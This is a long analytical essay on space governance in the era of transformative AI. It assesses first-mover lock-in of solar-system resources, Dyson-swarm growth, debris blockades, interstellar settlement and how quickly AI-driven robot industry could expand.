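# Space governance as a priority in preparing for transformative AI

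## What space governance means and why AI changes its timing

Space governance is the body of laws, treaties, licenses and norms that regulate what people do beyond Earth. Most of it concerns satellites: who may launch them, which radio frequencies they may use, and what their owners must do to keep them from colliding. Since about 2020, a small group of philosophers and strategists has focused instead on who should control space resources (the energy, materials, orbits and territory beyond Earth) once somebody can use them on a very large scale. Some of them want governments to agree on at least a few rules before advanced AI arrives, because they think AI could bring large-scale expansion into space within decades. Most people who consider the matter would guess centuries.

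### Everyday rules and the allocation question

Everyday space governance already has many problems to address. According to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), the number of active satellites rose from roughly 1,000 in 2014 to about 11,000 in 2025, and they share their orbits with about 1.2 million pieces of debris larger than a centimeter. Every collision creates more debris, and in the worst case, known as Kessler syndrome, collisions set off further collisions until some orbits become unusable. Large constellations can also interfere with one another's radio signals. American regulators have made some progress. In 2024 the Department of Commerce began to take over civilian satellite tracking from the military, and the Federal Communications Commission has issued its first fine for a satellite that its operator failed to dispose of properly. But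 no international authority both monitors and enforces traffic rules in orbit, as the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours notes in its problem profile *Space governance*. The profile also lists arms control among nearer-term concerns, because a country that suddenly lost its early-warning satellites might not know whether it was under nuclear attack.

Every operator loses when orbits fill with debris, so every operator has some interest in common rules for debris and traffic, and governments can revise a rule that works badly. Allocating very large resources is closer to dividing a continent, because what one party takes, the others do not get. A first mover (the state or company that begins large-scale use before its rivals) might take so much that the allocation could no longer be revised.

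The two kinds of question overlap, because a seemingly routine decision, such as licensing a small mining mission, could affect far larger claims. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that governments will probably settle the rights over asteroid mining soon, and that the answer could become a precedent for those claims.

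### How much energy is at stake

Sunlight gives the simplest measure. The Sun radiates about equally in all directions, so by the time its light has traveled as far as Earth it has spread over a sphere of radius d = 149.6 million kilometers, whose area is 4πd². Earth, with a radius R of 6,371 kilometers, blocks a disc of area πR². The share of the Sun's output that Earth intercepts is therefore

πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)² = (6,371 ÷ 299,200,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

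or about one part in 2.2 billion. (MacAskill and Moorhouse write "around two-billionths", which is too high by a factor of about four; presumably they meant one part in two billion. The correct figure makes their point slightly stronger, since even more of the light misses Earth.)

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humanity uses energy at roughly 0.01 percent of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to Earth. Solar collectors on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times present consumption. But energy use on Earth can only grow so far, and any growth beyond that limit has to happen elsewhere. Other power sources would not raise the limit very much. If fusion plants produced half as much power as Earth receives from the Sun, their waste heat alone would warm the planet by tens of degrees Celsius.

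The usual example of "somewhere else" is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Even a small part of one would matter. An actor that captured one millionth of the Sun's output would have about 2,200 times the energy of all the sunlight falling on Earth, or about 22 million times what humanity uses today. This is why the advocates worry about an actor seizing even a small part of the solar system.

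MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that probes from Earth could in principle reach about 10 billion galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars. "Cosmic endowment" is the usual name for all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach.

All of these figures are physical upper limits. They don't indicate what a swarm would cost to build or whether anyone would find a use for that much power.

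### Why AI might bring the question forward

None of this is urgent at ordinary growth rates. The table shows how long energy use would take to grow from today's level to three higher levels, at a steady 2 percent a year (a doubling every 35 years) and at one doubling a year.

| Level of energy use | Multiple of today's use | Doublings needed | Years at 2 percent growth | Years at one doubling a year |
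|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 10,000 | 13 | about 465 | 13 |
| One millionth of the Sun's output | 22 million | 24 | about 850 | 24 |
| The Sun's whole output | 22 trillion | 44 | about 1,550 | 44 |

Space governance could wait if its problems weren't going to arise until the twenty-fifth century, but they might arise in the 2040s or 2050s if growth is fast enough. The argument for urgency therefore depends on whether anything could move growth from the slow column toward the fast one.

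Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how it could happen in stages, beginning with an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does most AI research, so AI progress becomes very fast. In March 2025 they estimated that companies were expanding their hardware for running AI models about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let the "population" of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4 percent a year. Total research effort would therefore grow much faster once AI contributes as much research as people do.

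Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects and calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. In their conservative scenario, it grows ten-million-fold. Even after a further large discount for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, provided that nobody agrees to slow down.

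The next stage is an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows very fast once AI and robots can build more robots and factories with little human labor. Today a factory owner who keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to work with them. If robots can do that work and also make more robots, the shortage disappears and output can compound. MacAskill and Moorhouse think doubling times of a few years, or even months, are possible. The same would apply off Earth to machines that can copy themselves from local materials, because a rocket would have to carry only the first few.

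The estimate is weakest for space industry, the field most relevant to space governance. It averages over all fields of research, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the biggest gains in subjects such as mathematics and computer science, where much of the work can be done through thinking and simulation. Rockets and orbital factories require physical testing, and travel times can be long. Stanford University notes that a trip to the outer solar system can take ten years or more. A century of progress in general therefore might not include a century of progress in space industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse also put only roughly even odds on AI research feeding back on itself strongly enough to accelerate, though they still consider an intelligence explosion more likely than not this century and think it may well begin within a decade.

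Ordinary progress in rocketry has already cut launch costs from roughly $50,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle to less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, according to 80,000 Hours, and SpaceX is aiming for around $10. But cheap launches alone would not produce a Dyson swarm. 80,000 Hours says that building or settling widely beyond Earth looks very difficult without sophisticated, widespread automation of engineering, which is a reason to expect transformative AI before large-scale expansion.

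### What the law allows today

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the foundation of space law. Under Article II, no state may appropriate any part of outer space, whether by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation" or in any other way. Article IV bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit and military bases on celestial bodies, and Article VI makes governments responsible for authorizing and supervising their companies. Article I leaves all states free to use space, on the condition that they do so for the benefit of all countries. The treaty contains no explicit rule on who owns ore or ice after it is extracted, no limit on how much anyone may take, and no formula for sharing the benefit. National laws have filled part of this gap in favor of miners. The United States recognized private property rights in space resources in 2015, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have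 also passed space resource laws. The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States promotes for exploring the Moon and other bodies, likewise treat extraction as compatible with the treaty. Uzbekistan became the 77th country to sign them on October 19, 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*), but China and Russia have not signed. A working group of COPUOS, the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, is slowly discussing the legal questions around resource extraction.

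Suppose a company puts a billion solar collectors into orbit around the Sun without claiming any territory. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the company would still own the collectors, and its home government would keep jurisdiction over them. But anyone who came later would find the best orbits full and some of the sunlight already taken. A lawyer could call this the free use that Article I protects or the appropriation by use that Article II forbids, and the text does not settle which. No one has had to resolve the question because such a project has not yet been possible.

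### How the idea developed

By early 2020, writers in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how people can do the most good, were already calling for a framework to be agreed before large-scale space settlement began. One of their reasons was that rules would be hard to enforce at a distance. Even a light-speed message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, so settlers would need to carry any rules with them from the start. These writers thought settlement might begin within the next few centuries. They discussed AI chiefly as an objection to agreeing a framework early, since powerful AI systems might not follow what lawyers had agreed beforehand.

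Moorhouse's profile for 80,000 Hours, first published in 2022 and updated since, develops the case for space governance by describing two routes to settlement. In the slow one, settlements spread over a century or more, and an early founding document might do for them what the US Constitution did for a country that grew more than a hundredfold. In the fast one, a burst of self-replicating probes settles most of the places that anyone will ever settle. The profile also keeps the objection that AI is partly a reason to work on something other than space governance, because if the highest-stakes scenarios depend on advanced AI, perhaps people should focus on the AI itself.

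In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that AI makes space governance urgent. They listed it as a "grand challenge", a development whose handling would significantly affect the value of the future, alongside AI takeover, new weapons and the moral status of digital minds. They gave two reasons. First, a country or company with a temporary technological lead could turn it into overwhelming material superiority by taking the solar system's resources, without attacking anyone. Second, the first allocation of other star systems might be permanent.

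MacAskill took the subject further that August in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), published by Forethought, the research group that also published the earlier piece. He treats delay and allocation as separate tasks. Governments could try to postpone large-scale extraction and settlement to keep humanity's options open. MacAskill expects that they probably won't, in which case the task is to improve on the likely default of "seizers keepers", where whoever grabs a resource first holds it indefinitely. Few officials discuss any of this, he writes, presumably because they consider very rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years extremely unlikely. He cautions that the proposals are lightly vetted and that many of the essay's ideas may turn out to be misguided or even harmful.

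### The case as a chain of premises

The full argument for acting early requires all five of its premises to be true. If each has a 70 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 17 percent, so doubts that seem minor individually add up. Advocates can answer that a 17 percent chance of influencing something this large is still worth a lot of effort.

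1. The stakes are large. Almost all the energy and matter that anyone could ever use lies beyond Earth, and it makes a great difference who controls it and for what purpose.

2. The outcome is lasting. Early control of space resources would lead to lock-in, an outcome that is very hard or impossible to change, so later generations could not simply correct a bad start.

3. It may come soon. Transformative AI could arrive within decades, and large-scale use of space could follow closely enough that governments would have little time to negotiate once they saw it coming.

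4. Early action is possible. Governments could agree on something useful now, while the winners are still unknown. It might be a modest clause in a new treaty, or an if-then agreement, a rule that takes effect only when a stated trigger occurs. Forethought offers as one possible trigger the moment when the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's.

5. Early rules can hold. An agreement made in the 2020s would still constrain states and companies after AI had made some of them far more powerful than the rest. This premise has an awkward relationship with the claim that expansion may come soon. A short wait leaves less time for an agreement to decay, but 80,000 Hours warns that transformative AI could bring political and social change on a scale that washes early work on space governance away.

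## How control of space resources could become permanent

A later generation can repeal a bad mining law, but it would have much more trouble removing whoever had used that law to take most of the solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse give two arguments for urgency, one about growth in the solar system and one about settling other stars, and these depend on different premises.

### The growth argument

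1. A state or company with a temporary technological lead starts large-scale industry in space before its rivals.
2. That industry uses its output to build more of itself, so rivals that start later stay far behind.
3. Energy and materials are so much more plentiful beyond Earth that the leader's space industry eventually dwarfs everything on Earth.
4. Nobody stops the leader while stopping it is still possible.

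If all four premises are true, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the leader could gain this advantage without making any other country poorer in absolute terms. That makes the fourth premise more plausible, because a government may struggle to justify a war against a rival that has taken nothing from it. They think other countries would be more likely to step in early if an exclusive grab of space resources plainly violated international law.

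Their historical precedent is Russia, which they say grew from a modest tsardom in the mid-1500s to an empire with 50 times the territory by 1900, partly thanks to better military technology, and is still powerful today largely because of the land it inherited. The 50-fold figure doesn't fit those dates. By the usual estimates, Muscovy covered about 430,000 square kilometers in 1462 and 2.8 million in 1533, and the empire covered about 22 million in 1900. Territory therefore grew about 50-fold from the mid-1400s, but only about eightfold from the mid-1500s.

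The analogy supports the idea that control of territory lasts. The Russian state collapsed in 1917 and again in 1991, and Moscow ended up with Siberia both times. The analogy gives much weaker support to the idea that territory brings dominance. Russia had vastly more land than Japan in 1905 and still lost a war to it, because Russia lacked the people, railways and capital to use all that land. Advocates can reply that robots would supply their own labor in space. That may be right, but then the case depends on self-replicating machinery, and Russian history adds little to it.

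### What a head start is worth

Suppose that two rivals' industries both double every D years and that one rival starts L years earlier. As long as both keep doubling, the leader's industry will be 2^(L/D) times as large as the follower's. A four-year head start makes it about 8 percent larger if the doubling time is 35 years, but 16 times as large if the doubling time is one year. When there are no more resources to claim, that ratio becomes the division of property, so a leader 16 times as large would end up with about 94 percent of the resources.

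Jordan Stone, a doctoral student at Imperial College London who works on space governance, has estimated the first-mover advantage in building a Dyson swarm. In his model, the first mover mines asteroids, makes solar collectors from the material and uses their power to mine more. Its collector area grows to about 80 times the initial area after four years and about 150 times after five. If it began with $500 million worth of collectors, a rival that reacted four years later would need about $40 billion worth to catch up.

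Forty billion dollars is within reach of a large state or even a large company. SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026 was worth $75 billion, as Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse note in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (2026). Stone's stronger argument is that manufacturing and launching that many collectors might take so long that the leader would have moved out of reach again. But a follower could copy the leader's designs and would probably pay less per collector. Growth also slows in Stone's figures, where the fifth-year multiple is 150 rather than the roughly 240 it would be at the pace of the first four years. He has not published the full model, so it's hard to know how much the 80-fold figure depends on his assumptions.

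This scenario depends on the rival doing nothing for four years. A country able to build self-replicating industry in space could presumably build it on Earth too, and every country with that technology would want to use it quickly. One critic compared waiting even a year to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. Stone replies that a gap could open anyway. The leader might already own most of the mining equipment in space or make an investment so large that no one else would consider it, or its rivals might be busy with a war.

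The leader might also hide what it was doing. Collectors a few millimeters thick are almost invisible from Earth when edge-on, and glare hides anything on the far side of the Sun. Stone is only about 20 percent confident that this could work, and thinks it would not work for long. Even 20 percent seems high, since developing the equipment would probably take a research program larger than Apollo, which would be very hard to keep secret.

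Shading could make a lead less secure. Collectors close to the Sun block light from reaching those farther out, so Stone expects owners to race inward until their equipment overheats or melts. He takes this as a reason to doubt that several owners could share the Sun stably. The leader would also be at risk, because a latecomer with more heat-resistant collectors could build inside the leader's swarm and take its light.

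### Whether the contest would end on Earth

Stone divides the competition for humanity's long-term future into three stages. On Earth, someone might win outright by controlling the most powerful AI or by mastering self-replicating machinery. If nobody does, the contest moves to the Sun, where someone might win by building a Dyson swarm. If nobody wins there either, it moves to the galaxy. Stone guesses that the Earth stage will settle about 70 percent of what matters and the Sun stage about 30 percent, with almost nothing left for the galaxy stage.

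He gives the galaxy so little weight because anyone who wanted it would do better to start by capturing the Sun's energy. If one rival put everything into a mission to Alpha Centauri while another built solar collectors at home, the builder could soon launch thousands of faster probes. It could also block the laser beam that the rival's craft needed to speed up or slow down. A swarm of collectors that captured 0.1% of the Sun's output would supply about 22 billion times humanity's present energy use, and ten more doublings would complete it.

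Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, has raised what may be the most serious objection to the growth argument. He suggests that Earth has so much room for growth that somebody might gain a decisive strategic advantage before going to space. His reasoning depends on the growth rate rising as an economy gets larger, which could happen if a larger economy runs more AI researchers and builds more robots. A 25 percent lead would then widen over time, whereas under ordinary exponential growth it would stay at 25 percent.

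A simple example shows how much. Let an economy of size Y grow at a rate proportional to the square root of Y:

dY/dt = kY^(3/2), which gives 1/√Y(t) = 1/√Y(0) − kt/2

If two economies start at sizes 1 and 0.8 and exchange no goods or ideas, the larger will be nearly 5 times the size of the other once it has grown 100-fold. Once it has grown 10,000-fold, which is about the most that Earth's sunlight could support, it will be about 160 times as large as the other, and it will hardly matter which one reaches the asteroids first.

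That example depends heavily on the two economies being isolated. If the smaller one can copy the larger one's technology, the gap widens less or not at all. Stone also answers that growth on Earth eventually reaches a limit, and that a country trailing on Earth could overtake the leader by starting a swarm first. But he allows that the Sun stage may matter very little.

The growth argument therefore holds only under fairly specific conditions. Leads must compound strongly enough to be decisive in space, but not so strongly that someone has already won on Earth, where nearly all industry is today. This could happen if, for example, two or three great powers grew at similar speeds until one pulled ahead by expanding off Earth.

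### Shutting rivals out

A leader that could not outgrow its rivals might try to keep them out of space. Stone, Avi Parrack and Moorhouse looked at two ways to do this. Soft lock-out means taking scarce assets before rivals can, without using force. Hard lock-out means using force to stop rivals from reaching space.

A first mover might achieve soft lock-out by filling the most useful orbits with data centers and claiming the best sites on the Moon. Versions of both are already in dispute. According to the consultancy AlixPartners, China filed for 203,000 satellite slots in December 2025, under international rules that favor whoever files first. On the Moon, the Artemis Accords provide for safety zones, areas around an operation where other parties are supposed to avoid interfering. A Georgia Tech article explains that critics in China and Russia object that a country could use these zones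 to claim strategically valuable sites in practice.

The effect would be small, though. Stone and colleagues estimate that soft lock-out could add $49 billion to $73 billion to the roughly $1 trillion cost of a rival presence in space. A government that thought its long-term independence was at stake would surely pay 5 to 7 percent more.

Hard lock-out would be a much bigger obstacle. Stone and colleagues examine doing this with a fleet of armed satellites that shoot down rockets during launch. Satellites in low orbit circle Earth about every 90 minutes, so only a few are within range of any given launch site at one time, and the fleet must be very large to keep every site covered. Stone and colleagues estimate that it would cost $150 billion to $390 billion to set up, or $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion over 20 years. The United States could afford that, and is already planning a similar system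 for missile defense, Golden Dome, at an estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

Those figures cover only today's fixed launch sites. Rivals could build more sites, or launch many rockets at once to overwhelm the few interceptors overhead. They could also attack the interceptors with anti-satellite weapons or threaten war on Earth. The threat of war would be quite believable, because a system that can destroy any rocket leaving Russia or China can also destroy many of their nuclear missiles. Both countries would therefore have reason to act before the system was finished.

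The United States is the obvious candidate for first mover. Once SpaceX's Starship rocket is in service, the US could have around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity, according to Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026). Parrack expects the US to build the means to lock others out but not to use them. American defense specialists are less confident about the US lead. CGSR (2025), a security research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported from a workshop that the US position in space "has eroded badly" and that the country is about to lose its long dominance. The two assessments may be compatible, since a country can launch nearly all the world's cargo and still have vulnerable satellites.

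Other countries are preparing for conflict too. France, for example, plans "bodyguard satellites" with lasers. Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* warns that without clear rules, space could become a restricted domain.

Stone and colleagues put about 10 percent on a baseline case in which space reflects the balance of power on Earth, and about 85 percent on a case in which growth in space, helped slightly by lock-out, gives the first mover a big lead that a well-resourced follower could still overcome. They put the remaining 5 percent or so on hard lock-out leading to a decisive strategic advantage. These estimates are judgments rather than model outputs, and the three researchers say there are other plausible routes to such an advantage. But although they take the danger seriously, they think a lead that rivals can overcome is by far the most likely outcome, which weakens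 any confident claim that early control would be permanent.

### Blocking launches with debris

Filling low orbit with debris looks like a cheaper way to lock others out. An actor could send its own self-sufficient machinery into deep space, then release huge numbers of metal pellets behind it. Moorhouse works through this possibility in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025). The expected number of fatal collisions for a rocket passing through the debris is

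E = nσvT

where n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic meter, σ the rocket's cross-section, v the speed at which fragments strike it and T the time it spends among them. The chance of getting through unharmed is e^(−E).

A rocket leaving Earth is exposed to orbital debris for only about eight minutes (T), while a satellite is exposed for years. With today's debris, Moorhouse estimates one fatal collision in about two million launches. He then considers a severe cascade of collisions, using pessimistic assumptions and far more mass in orbit than now, and gets an expected 0.25 fatal collisions per launch (E = 0.25). About 22 percent of launches would then fail, and each success would cost about 28 percent more. This would be disastrous for satellite operators, but people could still leave Earth.

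Pellets released deliberately would be worse. If they are all about a millimeter across and every hit is fatal, each kilogram adds about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ to E, the expected number of fatal hits per launch. At E = 10, a rival would need around 15,000 launches for an even chance of getting one through, but reaching that level would take about 59,000 tons of pellets. Rockets lifted only about 2,000 tons of payload in 2024. Moorhouse gives the requirement as 6,000 tons, apparently because of an error converting kilograms to tons, so a debris blockade is even less practical than he suggests. He also thinks the real requirement could be 10 to 1,000 times higher than his worst-case calculation, because many hits would do little harm.

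Rockets could also carry shields. A thin outer sheet breaks up a fast fragment and spreads its energy over a much larger area of the wall behind. Moorhouse calculates that an aluminum wall 0.66 centimeters thick would then be enough, and rocket tank walls are already about 0.5 centimeters thick. If shielding stopped 99 percent of the dangerous fragments, the blockader would have to put up 100 times as many for the same effect. Pellets designed to pierce shields might do better, though Moorhouse doesn't claim to know by how much. He still thinks the rocket probably has the advantage. The blockader would also wreck its own satellites, and other countries would have time to bomb its launch sites.

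### The settlement argument

The argument about other stars has four premises of its own.

1. Probes that can start new settlements are cheap to send for anyone who controls a modest part of the Sun's output.
2. A first mover's probes can reach most destinations before anyone else's.
3. Settled star systems are defense-dominant, meaning that holding territory there is much cheaper than taking it.
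4. The settlements stay loyal to the people who sent them, or at least to those people's aims.

MacAskill and Moorhouse support the claim about cost with a striking figure: less than a minute of the Sun's output could accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99 percent of the speed of light. That is one probe for each galaxy within reach, and each would have to copy itself to spread among its galaxy's stars. The figure is right. At that speed, the kinetic energy of one kilogram is

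(γ − 1)mc² = 6.09 × 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules

where γ = 1/√(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 7.09. Ten billion probes need 5.5 × 10²⁷ joules, and the Sun radiates 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so the whole fleet takes about 14 seconds. At humanity's present rate of energy use it would take about 10 million years. An actor with a millionth of the Sun's output could do it in five and a half months, which is why Stone thinks the contest for the Sun comes first.

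However, the calculation leaves out braking. A probe that arrives at 99 percent of light speed will fly past its destination unless it slows down, and if it brakes with a rocket, it has to carry the fuel all the way. The table shows how much energy the launch then requires, assuming it is perfectly efficient. Fusion could ideally provide an exhaust speed of at most about a tenth of light speed.

| Cruising speed | How the probe brakes | Launch mass per kilogram delivered | Solar output needed for 10 billion probes |
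|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of light speed | It doesn't | 1 kg | 14 seconds |
| 99% of light speed | Ideal antimatter rocket with light as its exhaust | 14 kg | 3.4 minutes |
| 99% of light speed | Fusion rocket, exhaust at 10% of light speed | 310 billion kg | 140,000 years |
| 50% of light speed | Fusion rocket, exhaust at 10% of light speed | 243 kg | 88 seconds |

Settlement at half the speed of light would still take very few resources, but probes at that speed could not reach the most distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried those galaxies out of range. The claim that settlement takes few resources therefore looks sound for nearby stars, though it depends on fitting everything a new civilization needs into something very small.

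Launching first does not guarantee reaching distant resources first, because a faster rival can overtake. Suppose one actor launches at 99 percent of light speed and a rival launches a year later at 99.9 percent. The rival catches up after about 110 light-years, a small fraction of the galaxy's width of roughly 100,000 light-years. To keep its lead across the galaxy, the first mover would have to travel at close to the highest speed anyone could ever reach.

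The race could also be wasteful. In a simple model, two parties each own half a galaxy and compete for a second one, which they will divide in proportion to the resources each uses in the race. Each does best by using half of what it has. They then split the second galaxy evenly, as they could have done without racing, and together they have used up a quarter of the two galaxies' combined resources.

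### Defense dominance and drift

The case for defense dominance is theoretical, because nobody has ever fought over a star system. MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that star systems "appear" to favor the defender. Stone roughly estimates that a defender with a Dyson swarm might need only a fifth of the attacker's effort, or perhaps as little as a twentieth.

His first reason is that a cloud of debris around the system would absorb the leading edge of an attack and give warning of the rest. The defender also has a star's energy and plenty of material nearby, while the attacker has to send everything across light-years. From 100 light-years away, the attacker sees the defenses as they were a century ago and has to wait at least another century to learn whether its strike worked. By then the defender may have rebuilt. An attacker that wants the system also has to capture and hold it, which is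 harder than destroying it.

These reasons apply to a mature settlement. A newly arrived probe has no swarm or debris cloud, and Stone expects fighting at that point to favor the attacker. He suggests this phase might last about 20 years. A rival that arrived during it could still contest the system, so the first mover needs a lead of decades at each star to be safe.

Military thinking about space near Earth also suggests that offense has the advantage. The RAND report *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain* (McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas) refers to a perceived offense dominance in space, and criticizes planners for often assuming an advantage in moving first without defining it. Satellites follow predictable paths and are easy to break. This is little evidence of how well a star surrounded by billions of collectors could be defended, but it does mean that a first mover could be vulnerable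 during the early years in the solar system, when its lead would still be small.

The claim that defense is dominant also covers only attackers who want to own what they attack. An enemy that wanted only to destroy a settlement, or to extort something by threatening to destroy it, wouldn't have to occupy it.

Even a perfectly defensible settlement might not stay loyal to its founder. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, by Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor, gives the example of two distant parties that agree to do something for each other, until one learns 2 million years later that the other has been cheating all along. The cheated party can stop cooperating, but it can't recover what it has already given. A founder would have the same trouble with its own colonies, which could change their aims long before anyone at home found out. Defense dominance would then protect the colony from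 its founder as well as from everyone else.

AI might prevent this kind of drift. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a regime could store its values in AI systems and copy them exactly, much as constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions survive for centuries. If that works, a founder could send identical, unchanging AI overseers to every star. If it doesn't, the first allocation might still keep latecomers out permanently, even as the people who made it lose control of nearly everything they claimed.

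## How soon after transformative AI a large space industry could begin

Nobody can lock in control of space resources without first building something very large in space. That requires three events, which people often treat as one when they estimate dates. First, transformative AI has to arrive. Then someone has to set up an industry off Earth that can maintain and expand itself without supplies from Earth. Finally, that industry has to outgrow Earth's. The whole sequence might take a few years or most of a century.

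### When transformative AI might arrive

AI already does a substantial share of AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude, the company's own model, led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. These figures rely on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the testing organization METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also shows quick progress and adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

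It is less clear how much all this speeds up research. Anthropic said in August that its research was significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. In a late November interview, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true, because if each advance is harder than the last, AI might do much of the work while progress continues at its old pace.

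Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive differ by decades. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually accurate forecasting record) said 2047. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion may well begin within a decade. Much of this gap is probably real disagreement, but part of it comes from definitions, since AI could transform the economy without beating nearly every professional at every desk job. The panel also answered before Anthropic published its estimate.

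Building mines takes physical work as well as desk work. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI that can do every remote job can also operate a robot. That seems right about controlling robots, but someone still has to manufacture them.

### Robots that build robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and were doubling their output every six months. Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, so that trend may not be a good guide to future production. Output of robotic arms, a mature product, was about 570,000 a year and doubling every eight years.

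Denain and Rivière think that if robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand is effectively unlimited, manufacturers could plausibly be making 5 million to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, or roughly one doubling every seven months from 2025. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Current world output of precision gears for the joints would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. These estimates assume that people run the factories. Denain and Rivière mostly set aside robots that build robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production.

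That feedback is what drives an industrial explosion. Let a robot economy produce, each year, goods worth *a* times its stock of machinery. If it spends a share *s* of those goods on new machinery and loses a fraction *d* of the stock to wear, then

growth rate = sa − d, and doubling time = ln 2 ÷ (sa − d)

With a = 1, s = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the stock doubles about every 21 months. If the owners reinvest 90 percent of output, it doubles in about 10 months. A government that can hold down consumption would therefore grow faster, which may be one reason why authoritarian states could have an advantage, a possibility that Tom Davidson and William MacAskill discuss in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

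Davidson and MacAskill divide the industrial explosion into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines copy themselves, and eventually manufacturers place individual atoms. They consider a case for doubling times as short as a week. Hadshar and Davidson (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, expect robot factories to build better robot factories as well as more of them, so growth should speed up as manufacturers gain experience. Very intelligent AI might learn more from each robot it built. If it learned ten times as much, it would reach any given doubling time after making a tenth as many robots, a one-time saving of about 3.3 doublings.

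Readers of Hadshar and Davidson disagree about what biology implies for how fast machines could replicate. Bacteria can double in under an hour, and one commenter argues that a superintelligence could design something better, since evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible replicator. But bacteria grow that fast only when surrounded by food, and a machine on the Moon has to make its inputs from rock. Another commenter mentions a much more cautious estimate, based on economic history, that accelerating growth might last for only about 1.5 orders of magnitude before hitting a bottleneck. That is about five doublings, far fewer than a large space industry needs, though the same commenter considers this estimate a weaker guide than studying particular bottlenecks.

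### Growing an industry from a small seed

An industry off Earth starts without suppliers, roads or a power grid. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello et al., 2016) describes in detail how it might grow anyway. Metzger and his colleagues, who worked at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, first published their model in 2012. Its outcome depends mainly on the mass of the starting equipment, the energy supply, the industry's doubling time and the share of parts it can make itself.

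The first set of equipment weighs only 7.7 metric tons and includes excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar cell maker, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people control from Earth. It cannot copy itself, so it builds a cruder second generation out of poor alloys, which weighs 2.5 times as much for the same work. Later generations get closer to modern quality, and by the sixth, the industry makes everything it needs.

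Energy comes from solar cells made on the Moon. Panels might supply power 70 percent of the time on high ground near the poles, compared with 40 percent nearer the equator. Building nearer the equator makes the final industry less than a tenth as large, because each generation has less time with power to build the next and the losses compound.

The doubling time depends on how long the equipment takes to produce its own weight in new equipment. The first set makes about 4 kilograms of parts an hour, so at 70 percent operation it needs

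7,700 kg ÷ (4 kg per hour × 0.7) = 2,750 hours

or a little under four months. The cruder second generation is 2.5 times as heavy, which raises this to about nine months. Metzger and colleagues assumed printers that make half a kilogram an hour each, several times faster than the commercial machines of the day. At the slower speeds, a generation could take as long as ten years.

The share of parts made locally matters more as the industry grows. If an industry of 10 million tons doubles every year and imports 1 percent of its new mass, it needs 100,000 tons a year from Earth, about 50 times what rockets lifted in 2024. Metzger and colleagues therefore plan for the lunar industry to make 90 percent of its electronics in the third generation, then 95, 99 and finally 100 percent.

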